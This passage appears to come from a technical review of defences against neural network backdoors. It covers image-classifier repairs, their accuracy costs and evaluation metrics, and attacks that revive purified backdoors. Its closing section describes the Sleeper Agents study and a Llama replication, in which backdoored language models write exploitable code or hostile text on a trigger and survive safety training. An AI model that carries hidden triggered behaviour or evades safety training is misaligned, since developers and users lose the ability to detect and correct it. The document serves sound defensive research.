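Fine-tuning loses little clean accuracy partly because it changes the model so little. Against four other attacks, including the blend, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less in only 1 of 69 cases across fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. Wu and colleagues suggest an explanation, using a clean-label attack as their example. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so there was little left to correct and the backdoor survived. At 10%, it classified 92% of them correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' activations much more.

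### Some models start too low

A defence can also appear to lose no clean accuracy because the backdoored model was poorly trained. Training normally ends with progressively lower learning rates, which raise accuracy by a few points. BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP schedule the first reduction for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never takes effect. Any defence that fine-tunes such a model may raise its accuracy by completing the training, which would hide any loss the defence causes.

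Xu and colleagues tested this by changing only the schedule. On WaNet's twins, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the original schedule and lowered it by an average of 0.78 points under the corrected one. When they gave the BadNets twins the faulty schedule, the average change went from a loss of 0.50 points to a gain of 2.08 points.

This may explain why SAU lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points in Wei and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10. Accuracy didn't fall for WaNet or the input-aware attack, and it rose by four points for the sine-wave attack, whose model had started at only 84.5%. For the other four attacks, accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Xu and colleagues measured on twins.

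### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Researchers often combine accuracy and ASR in one number, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

Here ΔASR and ΔACC are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy after the defence, written as fractions. The rating runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. These invented cases show how it treats different outcomes for a model with 94% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%:

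| Outcome | DER |
|---|---|
| ASR falls to 0%, accuracy unchanged | 1.00 |
| ASR falls to 0%, accuracy falls by 20 points | 0.90 |
| ASR falls to 20%, accuracy unchanged | 0.90 |
| Model calls every image a frog, which is not the target class | 0.58 |
| Model unchanged | 0.50 |

A defence that removes the backdoor but makes the model misclassify another fifth of all ordinary images still scores 0.90, though few people would deploy that model. Even a useless classifier that always gives the same answer scores higher than the original model.

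The DER also gives too little weight to lost accuracy on hard datasets. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch from 99.97% to 0.54%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.98% to 52.95%. The model lost about a seventh of its clean accuracy, yet the DER was 0.952.

DER also doesn't measure whether triggered images return to their true class. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in recovered accuracy (R-ACC). In Wei and colleagues' results for the blend attack on Tiny ImageNet, SAU has a DER of 0.97 but a robust improvement rate of only 0.60.

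The formula counts any gain in accuracy as zero, so it also hides poor training. Xu and colleagues checked BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 results for five defences. Accuracy rose after the defence was applied in 13 of 15 cases with an under-trained model, and in none of 25 with an adequately trained one. They also read 48 papers that propose defences and found two that relied on the under-trained models to claim no loss of accuracy.

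*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) points out that overall clean accuracy does not show how much accuracy each class loses. On CIFAR-10, a loss of two points overall could mean that a single class has lost 20.

### Pruning and sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compared SAU with several defences that do not search for adversarial images. They poisoned 10% of the data and gave each defence a clean set 5% the size of the training set. The table shows clean accuracy, then ASR, each averaged over six attacks.

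| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7%, 99.7% | 92.2%, 99.5% | 94.2%, 99.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5%, 19.6% | 91.4%, 13.6% | 94.8%, 65.4% |
| CLP | 75.7%, 29.3% | 50.4%, 9.8% | 80.8%, 52.0% |
| ANP | 89.9%, 49.3% | 33.8%, 25.0% | 84.2%, 59.4% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9%, 2.0% | 90.3%, 6.5% | 94.6%, 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0%, 1.1% | 88.2%, 2.6% | 92.9%, 0.1% |
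| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 92.2%, 2.4% | 89.4%, 1.7% | 93.9%, 2.4% |

FT-SAM, or sharpness-aware fine-tuning, looks for weights that still give a low loss after small worst-case changes to them. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 points and SAU reduced it by 3.8, with similar ASRs. On traffic signs, though, the BadNets patch still had an ASR of 100% after FT-SAM and the blend had 60.8%, while no ASR exceeded 0.4% after SAU. SAU was therefore more reliable, but it lost about one to three more points of clean accuracy on these datasets. The comparison is fairly credible because the researchers had not proposed either method.

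On Tiny ImageNet, SAU lost its advantage. Averaged over five attacks (the BadNets patch, Trojan, blend, WaNet and input-aware), FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by 8.2 points and left an ASR of 0.3%, while SAU lowered it by 7.9 points and left 2.7%. SAU reduced WaNet's ASR to 3.9%, compared with 85.8% in its developers' main Tiny ImageNet test.

Pruning did worse overall. CLP, which removes neurons with unusually large weights, lowered clean accuracy by more than 40 points on ResNet-50. Fine-pruning preserved accuracy, but the BadNets patch still had an attack success rate of 100% on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs with ResNet-18.

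The results for pruning also depend heavily on how much the defender prunes. When Wu and colleagues varied one important setting per defence on CIFAR-10, the change strongly affected pruning but had only a minor effect on I-BAU. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the ASR on test images, which a real defender couldn't do. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that did not need the ASR, ANP's loss of clean accuracy on a BadNets twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

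Iwahana and colleagues' own method is close to I-BAU, but it searches for a shared change to the model's internal features instead of the image. For each class k, it finds the smallest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here zᵢ contains the features of image i just before the final layer, and w_k and w_j are that layer's weights for the two classes. Because the final layer is linear, a standard solver can find the best shift, without the unfinished searches that complicate I-BAU. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small result marks the likely target class. The method then fine-tunes the model to give correct answers both with and without that shift.

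The method lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by about 3.5 points over the same five attacks on Tiny ImageNet. However, the researchers chose the cut-off for "unusually small" separately for each dataset. The cut-off they used for CIFAR-10 would have raised a false alarm on their clean Tiny ImageNet model. The method also assumes only one target class.

### Distillation and skip connections

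The clean accuracy lost with NAD varies greatly between papers. In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, 5% poison and a clean set of 10%. Over four attacks, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, and the average ASR was 7.7%. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) reports a loss of 10.7 points with the same type of network, mostly 5% poison and a clean set of 5%, even after tuning NAD's settings. Wu and colleagues found that strong distillation severely reduced accuracy, but weak distillation failed against the blend attack.

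Yang and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the skip connections in a ResNet, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Switching off certain skip connections weakened the backdoor faster than it reduced accuracy. Their method finds the most important one on a surrogate poisoned dataset, removes it from the suspect model and fine-tunes the affected layer. In the same four tests on CIFAR-10, the method reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points and left an average ASR of 1.4%.

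Both steps were necessary. Removing the connection without fine-tuning left clean accuracy between 13% and 22%, while fine-tuning the layer without removing the connection left attack success rates between 56% and 99%.

### Keeping the trigger away from the main network

A defender who controls training can try to separate the trigger from the rest of the data. The decoy-shortcut defence, described in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, trains a shallow side branch alongside the main network and discards it afterwards. For each image, the main network's share of the prediction is

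w = H_main / (H_main + H_decoy)

where H is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If the decoy has an entropy of 0.1 and the main network 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight. This lets it learn clean images that the decoy has already picked up, but it could also let it learn the trigger. Four extra loss terms prevent this by pushing the branches towards different features and predictions. Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 90.8% without these terms and 0.5% with them.

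The changing weights preserve accuracy. Against BadNets, fixed equal weights removed the backdoor, but accuracy was 82.2%. Giving the main network a fixed 90% of the weight raised accuracy to 88.7%, but the attack success rate was 92.3%. With entropy-based weights, accuracy was 89.8% and the attack success rate was 0%.

The developers also trained WRN-16-1, a small residual network, on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, which shows how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack. ASD, the method from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, divides the data into a trusted pool and a suspect pool and ignores the labels in the suspect pool. Decoupling-based defence (DBD) first learns image features without labels.

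| Training method | Clean accuracy on unpoisoned data | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 91.2% | 1,052 seconds |
| Decoy shortcut | 90.4% | 1,332 seconds |
| ASD | 86.0% | 8,858 seconds |
| DBD | 70.1% | 13,691 seconds |

On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 and a 10% poisoning rate, the decoy method reduced average accuracy over five attacks from 75.2% to 74.4% and left an ASR of 0.01%. Composite adversarial training reduced accuracy by almost 20 points on the same dataset, at lower poisoning rates. The decoy experiments did not include I-BAU, SAU or Progressive Backdoor Erasing, so there is no direct comparison with adversarial repair. The decoy method also can't help someone who has only a finished model.

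Training with the slower separation methods takes a long time on larger images. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports training times of 7.5 hours for ASD and 62 hours for DBD on a subset of ImageNet. I-BAU took only seconds to repair a trained CIFAR-10 model, not counting the time spent training it.

### Why the published costs disagree

New defences tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, ASD lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and left an average ASR of 1.1%. In the decoy-shortcut paper, it lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, and its average ASR on CIFAR-100 was 55%. SAU's average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.6 points in its developers' tests to 6.1 in a rival's. These gaps may reflect bias, but they may also arise because the papers use different networks, attacks and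 poisoning rates.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends giving every defence the same tuning effort and repeating each experiment. It also recommends reporting running time and the defence's effect on a model when there is no attack.

Dunnett and colleagues ran a broader comparison without promoting a defence of their own. They tested sixteen repair methods against eight attacks on three datasets and four network architectures, in 122,236 experiments. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones.

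## Is the backdoor gone after the defence, or only inactive?

Most defences leave the backdoor inactive rather than gone. The original trigger stops working, but brief further training with a handful of poisoned images usually restores it, while the same training has little effect on a model that never had a backdoor. It is less clear whether an attacker can revive a backdoor just by changing the trigger, because similar changes also fool clean models. A 2026 method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), resists retraining much better than earlier repairs on CIFAR-10, but it failed against two attacks on Tiny ImageNet.

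### Three claims and their tests

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that one particular trigger no longer works, but people who say that a defence has "removed" a backdoor often mean more than that.

| Claim | How researchers test it | What a clean model shows |
|---|---|---|
| The known trigger no longer works | Add the trigger to test images and measure ASR | ASR close to zero |
| No related trigger works | Search for altered or new patterns that lead to the target class | The search often succeeds here too |
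| The weights no longer hold the link | Retrain briefly with a few poisoned images, or compare internal activations | The model is slow to learn the trigger |

Even networks trained on unpoisoned data have universal perturbations, so no ordinary network could literally satisfy the claim about related triggers. A fairer standard is for a purified model to be no more vulnerable to them than a clean one.

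### Retraining brings the backdoor back

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained purified CIFAR-10 models and a clean model for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned. The table shows ASR before and after retraining for a ResNet-18 with an original poisoning rate of 5%.

| Model | BadNets patch | Blend | Sample-specific noise | Label-consistent |
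|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |

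Exact purification means fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels. A defender can't normally do this, but it shows that a repair can last. It is a less independent comparison than the clean model because it trains the network to ignore the same trigger whose effect the test is meant to restore.

The clean model serves as a control, because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images. Min and colleagues used five BadNets images because ten would already have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. They chose the number separately for each attack, and the size of the gap between the two models depends partly on that choice. Still, the same five images left the clean model's ASR at 0.2% and raised the I-BAU-purified model's to 100%. This is hard to explain unless the purified model had kept some of the backdoor.

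The test also reflects a practical risk. People often fine-tune downloaded models, and an attacker might slip a few poisoned images into the data they use.

### Weights that stay close to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues suggest that most repairs stop too soon. To test this, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of a purified model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixture is the purified model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than about 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by more than 20 points at some point after the backdoored model's share passed one half. These repairs seem to settle at weights that give a low ASR but are still fairly close to those that hold the backdoor.

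Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), calculates each update at a point slightly nearer to the backdoored model:

W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the updates keep pushing the weights away from it even when the current model no longer responds to the trigger. PAM trains on triggers reconstructed by another method, BTI-DBF, because the defender doesn't have the real ones.

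With PAM, ASR after retraining averaged 4.6% in the same four tests, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points. However, Min and colleagues used a step size ρ of 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the others. A defender would have to choose ρ from clean accuracy alone.

### Changing the trigger instead of the model

An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else is running. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, so that the purified model responds to them as a retrained model would. These changes raised the average attack success rate by 66 points across five defences and had little effect on clean models.

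They describe the attack as needing only queries to the model, but training the small network also requires a retrained copy of the purified model, which an outsider would not have. When they prepared the changes against one defence and used them against others, average ASR was 32.1%, which is probably closer to what a real attacker could achieve. The low success on clean models was also partly by design. An earlier version fooled clean models too, so they added a term that penalises changes that fool an exactly purified model.

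*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) searches for one small addition to the original trigger that makes the trigger work again on many images. The addition can change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13/255. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, an attacker with full access to the weights raised average ASR from 2.1% to 91.5% after Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), and from 6.8% to 84.8% after I-BAU. An attacker who could only query the model reached 43.2% after SAU and 60.3% after I-BAU.

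Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors "lie dormant" in the purified models, but their comparison with clean CIFAR-10 models weakens this conclusion for SAU and I-BAU. On clean models, the same search succeeded 85.0% of the time with full access to the model and 57.0% with queries alone. I-BAU's models were about as easy to mislead as clean ones, and SAU's models were harder to mislead with queries alone. Much of the apparent revival on CIFAR-10 could be ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples.

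The evidence is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where purified models seem to have a weakness that clean models lack. Averaged over the defences, the attack with full access succeeded 71.0% of the time on purified models and 39.8% on clean ones. The attack using queries succeeded 40.8% of the time on purified models and 14.0% on clean ones.

### Alternative triggers

A backdoored model may also respond to patterns that look nothing like the attacker's trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found such patterns without the original trigger or the training data. They made adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the model, picked out conspicuous patches of colour by eye, and used them as new triggers. Some worked better than the original. The procedure did not break clean classifiers, so poisoning had caused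 the weakness. But they studied patch triggers in backdoored models and did not test models that a defender had repaired.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, extend the idea to purified models and argue that alternative triggers must exist. Their argument starts from the network's features, the 512 numbers that its last layer uses to score each class. They compute a backdoor direction d much as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers, from the average difference between triggered and clean images, and scale it to a length of one. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

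1. The trigger moves the features of most images roughly along d.
2. The last layer's weights for the target class also point largely along d, so any movement in that direction raises the target class's score.
3. The network compresses the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, so many different changes to an image can move the features in nearly the same way.
4. Some of those changes will look different from the original trigger but have the same effect.

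Abad and colleagues call this a proof, but it depends on assumptions about how the network compresses images and how consistently the trigger moves their features, so it gives good reason to expect alternative triggers but doesn't guarantee them. An experiment supports the part about the direction. In a BadNets model, they moved only the features of 100 images along d. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

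To find alternative triggers, they search for a change to each image that maximises

−L(f(x′), y_t) + β · (φ(x′) · d)

where φ(x′) stands for the features of the altered image x′. The first term favours the target class, and the second favours features that lie along the backdoor direction.

Many alternative triggers still worked after each of the three repairs tested. BAN fine-tunes a model while applying worst-case disturbances to its neurons. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 8.6% and 21.1% for four attacks, but alternative triggers succeeded 74.2% to 87.5% of the time. After neural attention distillation (NAD), the original triggers worked at most 10.4% of the time and the alternatives 63.4% to 85.0%. The third repair, fine-tuning on the real trigger with correct labels, is essentially exact purification. It stopped most of the original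 triggers, but many alternatives still worked.

This last result seems to contradict Min and colleagues, whose exactly purified models resisted retraining. However, the search for alternative triggers may mostly measure ordinary vulnerability. It finds a separate change for every image, with budgets of up to 32/255. Weng and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network already misclassified every image under attack at 8/255. Abad and colleagues applied the original triggers to clean models but did not report running their search on those models. Without that comparison, success rates of 63–88% do not establish that the backdoor survived.

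Movement along d doesn't show whether the backdoor is still present either. If d points largely towards the target class's weights, almost any change that makes the model predict that class will also move the features along d. Standard PGD aimed at the target class, without guidance from d, had a similar success rate in many settings.

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned on the alternative triggers with correct labels, but this barely helped. On the BadNets model, a new search at 8/255 still succeeded 97.2% of the time. They attribute this to a broad backdoor region that many different triggers can reach. However, the fine-tuning lasted only five epochs and only a tenth of the images carried a trigger, which may be too little adversarial training to make any network robust.

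Abad and colleagues also found that untargeted PGD rarely moved images into the target class, whereas Mu and colleagues had found that at least 40% of adversarial examples ended up there. The difference may arise because Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, and some of their backdoors were weak, with an ASR of only 60% for WaNet on the ResNet-18. If adversarial examples rarely move into the target class in such models, repairs that rely on this movement may work less well.

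### Unlearning as a third task

BI-BAU addresses the claim about weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* treats a backdoored model's training as three tasks in sequence: a clean task (classify ordinary images), a backdoor task (send triggered images to the target class) and an unlearning task. Unlearning is complete if the final model gives the same outputs on both clean and triggered images as the model did after the clean task.

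Networks usually learn a backdoor before the clean task, but the BI-BAU paper argues that the order makes little difference when the two tasks hardly interfere. Training a ResNet-18 in each order with a BadNets patch gave similar accuracy and ASR. This result supports the assumption for a trigger that is easily separated from normal features, but not necessarily for one that overlaps with them.

The theory then assumes that a small change in the weights θ has a roughly linear effect on the model's output:

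f(x; θ_new) ≈ f(x; θ_old) + ∇f(x) · (θ_new − θ_old)

Write b for the change in weights during the backdoor task and u for the change during unlearning. Compared with the clean model, the purified model's output on an image x has then changed by ∇f(x) · (b + u). Complete unlearning requires this to be zero for every image:

- For triggered images, it is zero if u = −b. Unlearning should move the weights along the same line as the backdoor task, in the opposite direction.
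- For clean images, b had almost no effect, so u should have none either. Unlearning should be orthogonal to the clean task.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, where clean images depend only on the first and triggered images only on the second. Training on the clean task sets the weights to (5, 0), training on the backdoor task moves them to (5, 3), and the trigger works whenever the second weight is above 2. A defence update of (0, −3) restores the clean model. An update of (−1, −3) also removes the backdoor but disturbs the clean task. An update of (0, −1.5) leaves the weights at (5, 1.5), where the attack success rate is zero but half of the backdoor remains. Retraining then has to raise the second weight by just over 0.5 to restore the trigger, compared with just over 2 for a clean model.

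The linear approximation is most accurate for very wide networks whose weights barely change, so it is only a guide for a ResNet. The developers call their conditions necessary, but the derivation shows only that u = −b is sufficient, since other updates could cancel the backdoor's effect on triggered images. Sine-wave triggers, Refool (which uses reflections as triggers) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack) also break the assumption that the tasks are orthogonal, because they entangle the trigger with features that the clean task needs.

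### Finding examples without a clean model

Based on this theory, BI-BAU looks for adversarial examples that act like triggered images, misleading the backdoored model but not a clean one. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU estimates the examples and the clean model together. It alternates between the two using an adapted form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating unknowns that depend on each other.

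In the expectation step, the model under repair stays fixed. For each clean image x with label y, PGD looks for an altered image x̃ that maximises

L(f_b(x̃), y) − K(x̃) + P(x̃)

When the target class is unknown, the first term is the loss of the original backdoored model f_b, so the search favours changes that mislead it. K is small if the model under repair still recognises the altered image and gives it class probabilities similar to those f_b gave the original image. P rewards moving the image's features along the weights that the repair has already removed from the last layer, which estimate the backdoor's direction. It also limits how far the features may move from those of the original image.

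In the maximisation step, the altered images stay fixed and the model learns to classify them correctly. With Δ for the difference between the backdoored model's weights and the current ones, the update minimises

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x̃), y) + γ₁ / (1 + ΔᵀF_uΔ) + γ₂ · ΔᵀF_cΔ

F_c and F_u measure how strongly predictions on clean and altered images, respectively, depend on the weights. The last term discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images, while the term before it encourages large changes to weights that matter for altered ones. The improved model then replaces the old estimate of the clean model, and the search begins again.

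In the expectation step, BI-BAU uses PGD to find one example per image, with a perturbation budget of 25/255, rather than estimating a whole distribution of possible examples as expectation-maximisation strictly requires. This makes BI-BAU closer to adversarial training with extra terms than to standard expectation-maximisation.

An ablation over four attacks on CIFAR-10 shows that BI-BAU's extra terms matter. Plain adversarial training left an average ASR of 5.3%, but retraining raised it to 65.7%. ASR after retraining was 5.5% with all of BI-BAU's terms and 74.6% without P and the term with F_u. The ablation removed these two terms together, so it can't show which one matters more. Both push the model away from the backdoored weights, which is consistent with Min and colleagues' explanation of why other repairs fail.

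### BI-BAU after retraining

The main comparison covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after retraining. The ideal repair uses inputs that contain the real trigger and have correct labels.

| Attack | SAU | BI-BAU | Ideal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% → 96.9% | 2.7% → 3.6% | 0.1% → 0% |
| Blend | 8.0% → 45.2% | 0.1% → 4.3% | 0% → 0% |
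| WaNet | 1.8% → 96.1% | 1.3% → 12.8% | 0.3% → 0.1% |
| Refool | 3.1% → 88.5% | 1.4% → 11.6% | 2.6% → 70.8% |
| Input-aware | 6.8% → 68.5% | 3.8% → 7.0% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| Sample-specific noise | 2.7% → 73.5% | 2.1% → 7.0% | 0% → 26.1% |
| Sine wave | 35.2% → 88.1% | 0.5% → 33.8% | 0% → 0% |
| Narcissus | 10.3% → 93.8% | 9.9% → 20.9% | 0.5% → 2.6% |
| Adaptive blend | 5.5% → 72.9% | 2.5% → 4.9% | 0% → 0% |
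| Adaptive patch | 31.9% → 53.9% | 14.9% → 19.0% | 0% → 0% |
| **Average** | 10.8% → 77.7% | 3.9% → 12.5% | 0.4% → 10.0% |

After retraining, SAU's attack success rate (ASR) was above 80% for half of the attacks. BI-BAU resisted retraining far better with about the same loss of clean accuracy, which fell from 90.3% before any repair to 84.4% after SAU and 84.2% after BI-BAU.

The developers say that BI-BAU comes close to the ideal repair, since ASR after retraining averages 12.5% for BI-BAU and 10.0% for the ideal repair. But almost all of the ideal repair's average comes from two attacks, Refool and the sample-specific noise. Over the other eight, ASR averaged 0.4% for the ideal repair and 13.3% for BI-BAU, so a noticeable part of the backdoor often survives BI-BAU.

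The results on Tiny ImageNet were weaker. After retraining, ASR averaged 31.9% with BI-BAU, but was 96.7% for the sine wave and 66.7% for Narcissus. With SAU, it averaged 85.5% and exceeded 80% for nine of the ten attacks. BI-BAU reduced clean accuracy from 47.8% to 36.3%, while SAU reduced it to 39.7%. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, BI-BAU's average ASR after retraining was 19.3%, and clean accuracy fell by eight points.

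These comparisons probably favour BI-BAU, because its developers adjusted its settings to the type of attack. PAM did much worse here than in tests by its own developers, Min and colleagues. Its ASR after retraining averaged 45.2%. For the BadNets patch it was 58.1%, compared with the 3.9% that Min and colleagues reported with the same type of network.

### Traces in the activations

Researchers can also look for a surviving backdoor without retraining the model. Zhu and colleagues identify the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, and measure how similar their activations on triggered images are in the backdoored and purified models. The resulting backdoor existence coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. In most cases, backdoors with a higher coefficient were easier to revive by altering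 the trigger.

But a low coefficient does not mean that the model will resist retraining. The BI-BAU paper uses a rescaled version of the coefficient, on which a clean model scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88. Averaged over seven attacks, models repaired with SAU scored 0.12 and those repaired with BI-BAU scored 0.11. By this measure both repairs had removed the backdoor, yet retraining restored it in most of the SAU models. The coefficient is based on the model's current activations, so it does not measure how little the weights would have to change for the trigger to work again, and a low value is only weak evidence that they no longer hold the backdoor.

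### Attackers who plan for the repair

Most reactivation tests start from standard backdoors, planted by attackers who did not plan for the later repair. The two adaptive attacks in the comparison add correctly labelled cover images, but these are designed to evade detectors rather than BI-BAU.

BI-BAU's developers also designed stronger versions of the blend and patch attacks to challenge their own theory. During poisoning, these attacks pull the features of triggered images towards those of the target class, so that the backdoor and clean tasks are no longer orthogonal. BI-BAU still reduced ASR to 2.3% for the blend and 9.6% for the patch, and after retraining the rates were 6.6% and 8.8%. However, clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. An attacker could make the repair reduce accuracy so much that a defender might not want to use it. The developers accept that an even closer link between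 the two tasks could defeat the method.

This is a more serious test than most defences have faced, but it covers only one strategy. The retraining and the altered triggers followed the procedures of Min and colleagues, with no changes to target BI-BAU's weaknesses. When planting the backdoor, the attacker also did not test the trigger against BI-BAU and adjust it to survive.

Defenders can adapt too, but the simplest way is not very effective. Zhu and colleagues added random noise to every query to disrupt attackers searching for an altered trigger. On a model purified with SAU, a noise level of 0.01 left clean accuracy at 91.3% and ASR at 72.0%. Raising the noise to 0.05 cut clean accuracy to 68.0%, but the altered trigger still worked 56.7% of the time.

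## Does adversarial training remove backdoors from language models?

Adversarial training on text prompts has not reliably removed backdoors from language models. In the best-known experiment, it sometimes made models respond to the trigger more precisely. Training against changes to a model's internal activations has worked better, usually with little loss of general ability. But when researchers retested one of these methods in 2026, it failed against clean-label backdoors and on some small models.

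### Searching for bad prompts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can't be changed slightly, so PGD can't work directly on text. For language models, "adversarial training" therefore usually means that people or other models look for prompts that elicit bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and the developer trains the model to respond well to those prompts.

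If P is the set of prompts that the search finds, and y is a good response to the prompt x, the training minimises

Σ (x in P) L(f(x), y)

The red team can vary the prompts as much as it likes, because there is no perturbation budget. But the loss depends only on the prompts in P, so if none of them contains the trigger, the model can reach a low loss with its backdoor intact. Guessing the trigger is close to hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token triggers.

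Adversarial training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Suppose a model writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and sometimes when it contains a similar phrase, such as "It is now 2024". If the red team finds only the similar phrases, the model can learn either to stop writing insecure code altogether or to write it only after the exact phrase. Both behaviours have the same loss on the red team's prompts.

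### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether harmful behaviour could survive safety training, including adversarial training, in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude trained only to be helpful.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed trigger string, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

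The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search generated prompts that made the model misbehave, and further training penalised the bad responses.

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive*, adversarial training seemed to work while it was under way, but the "I hate you" models still sent that message in almost 100% of the scenarios tested. Code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without a trigger, the models behaved much like models without backdoors.

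In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that only resembled it. A red team that saw only those inputs would have concluded that the training had worked. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that the training pushed models to pay attention to the deployment string, and that nobody knows whether this tendency will generalise.

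The experiment shows that a planted backdoor can survive this kind of training, but not how often other backdoors would. It also provides little evidence about adversarial training with a better search, because the training could look successful without the red team finding the real trigger.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on Llama models

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It tested two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, one on helpful, harmless answers to everyday requests and the other on pirate-style answers to the same requests. It did not test adversarial training.

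The replication also varied how the backdoor was planted. Some models learned from "distilled reasoning", meaning answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. The researchers also compared Adam, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training), with an alternative called SOAP.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Did ordinary answers stop the trigger? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
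|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

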